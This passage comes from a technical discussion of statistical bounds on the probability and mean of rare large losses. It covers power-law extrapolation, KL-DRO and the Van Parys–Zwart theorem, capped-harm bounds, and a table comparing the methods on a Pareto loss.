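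The method fails if the losses stop following the power law somewhere beyond the recorded losses, as they would if a failure mode had not yet occurred. Deo's theory also covers some lighter tails, but not the lognormal's, which falls between those and power laws.

An analyst who distrusts the fitted tail index can assume only a minimum for it. If ten of 10,000 incidents exceeded 100 units, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of exceeding 100 units is 17 in 10,000. If the tail beyond that point falls at least as fast as 1/t, as it does for any power law with a finite mean, the probability of exceeding 1,000 units is at most 1.7 in 10,000, or about 1 in 5,900, at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't require estimating ξ, which is hard to do from few exceedances.

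### A result about gains, not harms

In recent work, Van Parys and Zwart study KL-DRO, which takes the worst expected value over all distributions within some KL divergence of the data. They prove that it is the least conservative estimator in a large class, even if the variance is infinite. But they estimate the mean of a non-negative gain and guard against overestimating it.

When a sample of gains misses a rare huge value, the estimate is too low, and for a gain an underestimate is safe. The theorem therefore gives only a lower limit on the mean when it is applied directly to harm. Gat's method and the betting test have the same limitation.

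Reversing the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric, does not work for unbounded harm. In one direction, as with the divergence balls described earlier, every distribution in the ball gives zero probability to losses larger than the largest on record. In the other, a ball of radius r allows a probability of 1 − e^(−r) to move to any loss, however large, so the worst-case mean is infinite.

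The result does apply to capped harm, because M − X is then a non-negative gain. With a million harmless events, a cap of $1 billion and a radius of 3 in a million, the second version of the ball puts the mean at no more than $3,000, the same limit that counting gives. Zhu and Duchi's betting test, applied to M − X, guarantees this limit with 95% confidence. Van Parys and Zwart's optimality theorem requires the permitted probability of error to shrink as the sample grows, so it does not cover a fixed 95% confidence level.

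They also find that variance regularization, a method related to the empirical Bernstein bound, overcompensates for outliers in heavy-tailed gains. For KL-DRO, the chance that an estimate is too cautious by a given amount falls exponentially with sample size, at the same rate as for the sample mean.

### The bounds compared

The table applies the methods to the Pareto loss with index 1.5, which exceeds 1,000 units once in 32,000 incidents and a million units once in a billion. The two counting methods use 10,000 incidents, of which ten exceeded 100 units and none exceeded 1,000. The other rows assume that the stated moments or the fitted power law are correct.

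| Method | Assumption | Bound at 1,000 units | Bound at 1 million units | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting exceedances | Independent losses from one distribution | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 3,300 | Never falls below 3/n |
| Counting above 100 units, then extrapolating | Tail falls at least as fast as 1/t | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 5.9 million | Misses new kinds of large loss |
| Markov's inequality | Mean of 3 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 333,000 | Data give no upper limit on the mean |
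| Moment of order 1.25 | Moment of 6 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 5.3 million | Data give no upper limit on the moment |
| Cantelli's inequality, harm capped at the threshold | Mean and variance of the capped harm | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 250 million | Estimating them leads back to 3/n |
| Mean with a decreasing density | Mean of 3, no bumps in the tail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Failure modes can cause bumps |
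| One-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin | Single peak, finite variance | none | none | Needs the variance |
| Deo's calibrated set, δ = 0.1 | Fitted power law continues | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 50 million | Depends on the fitted index |
| Empirical Bernstein or KL-DRO | Ceiling on harm | limits the mean only | limits the mean only | Limit grows with the ceiling |
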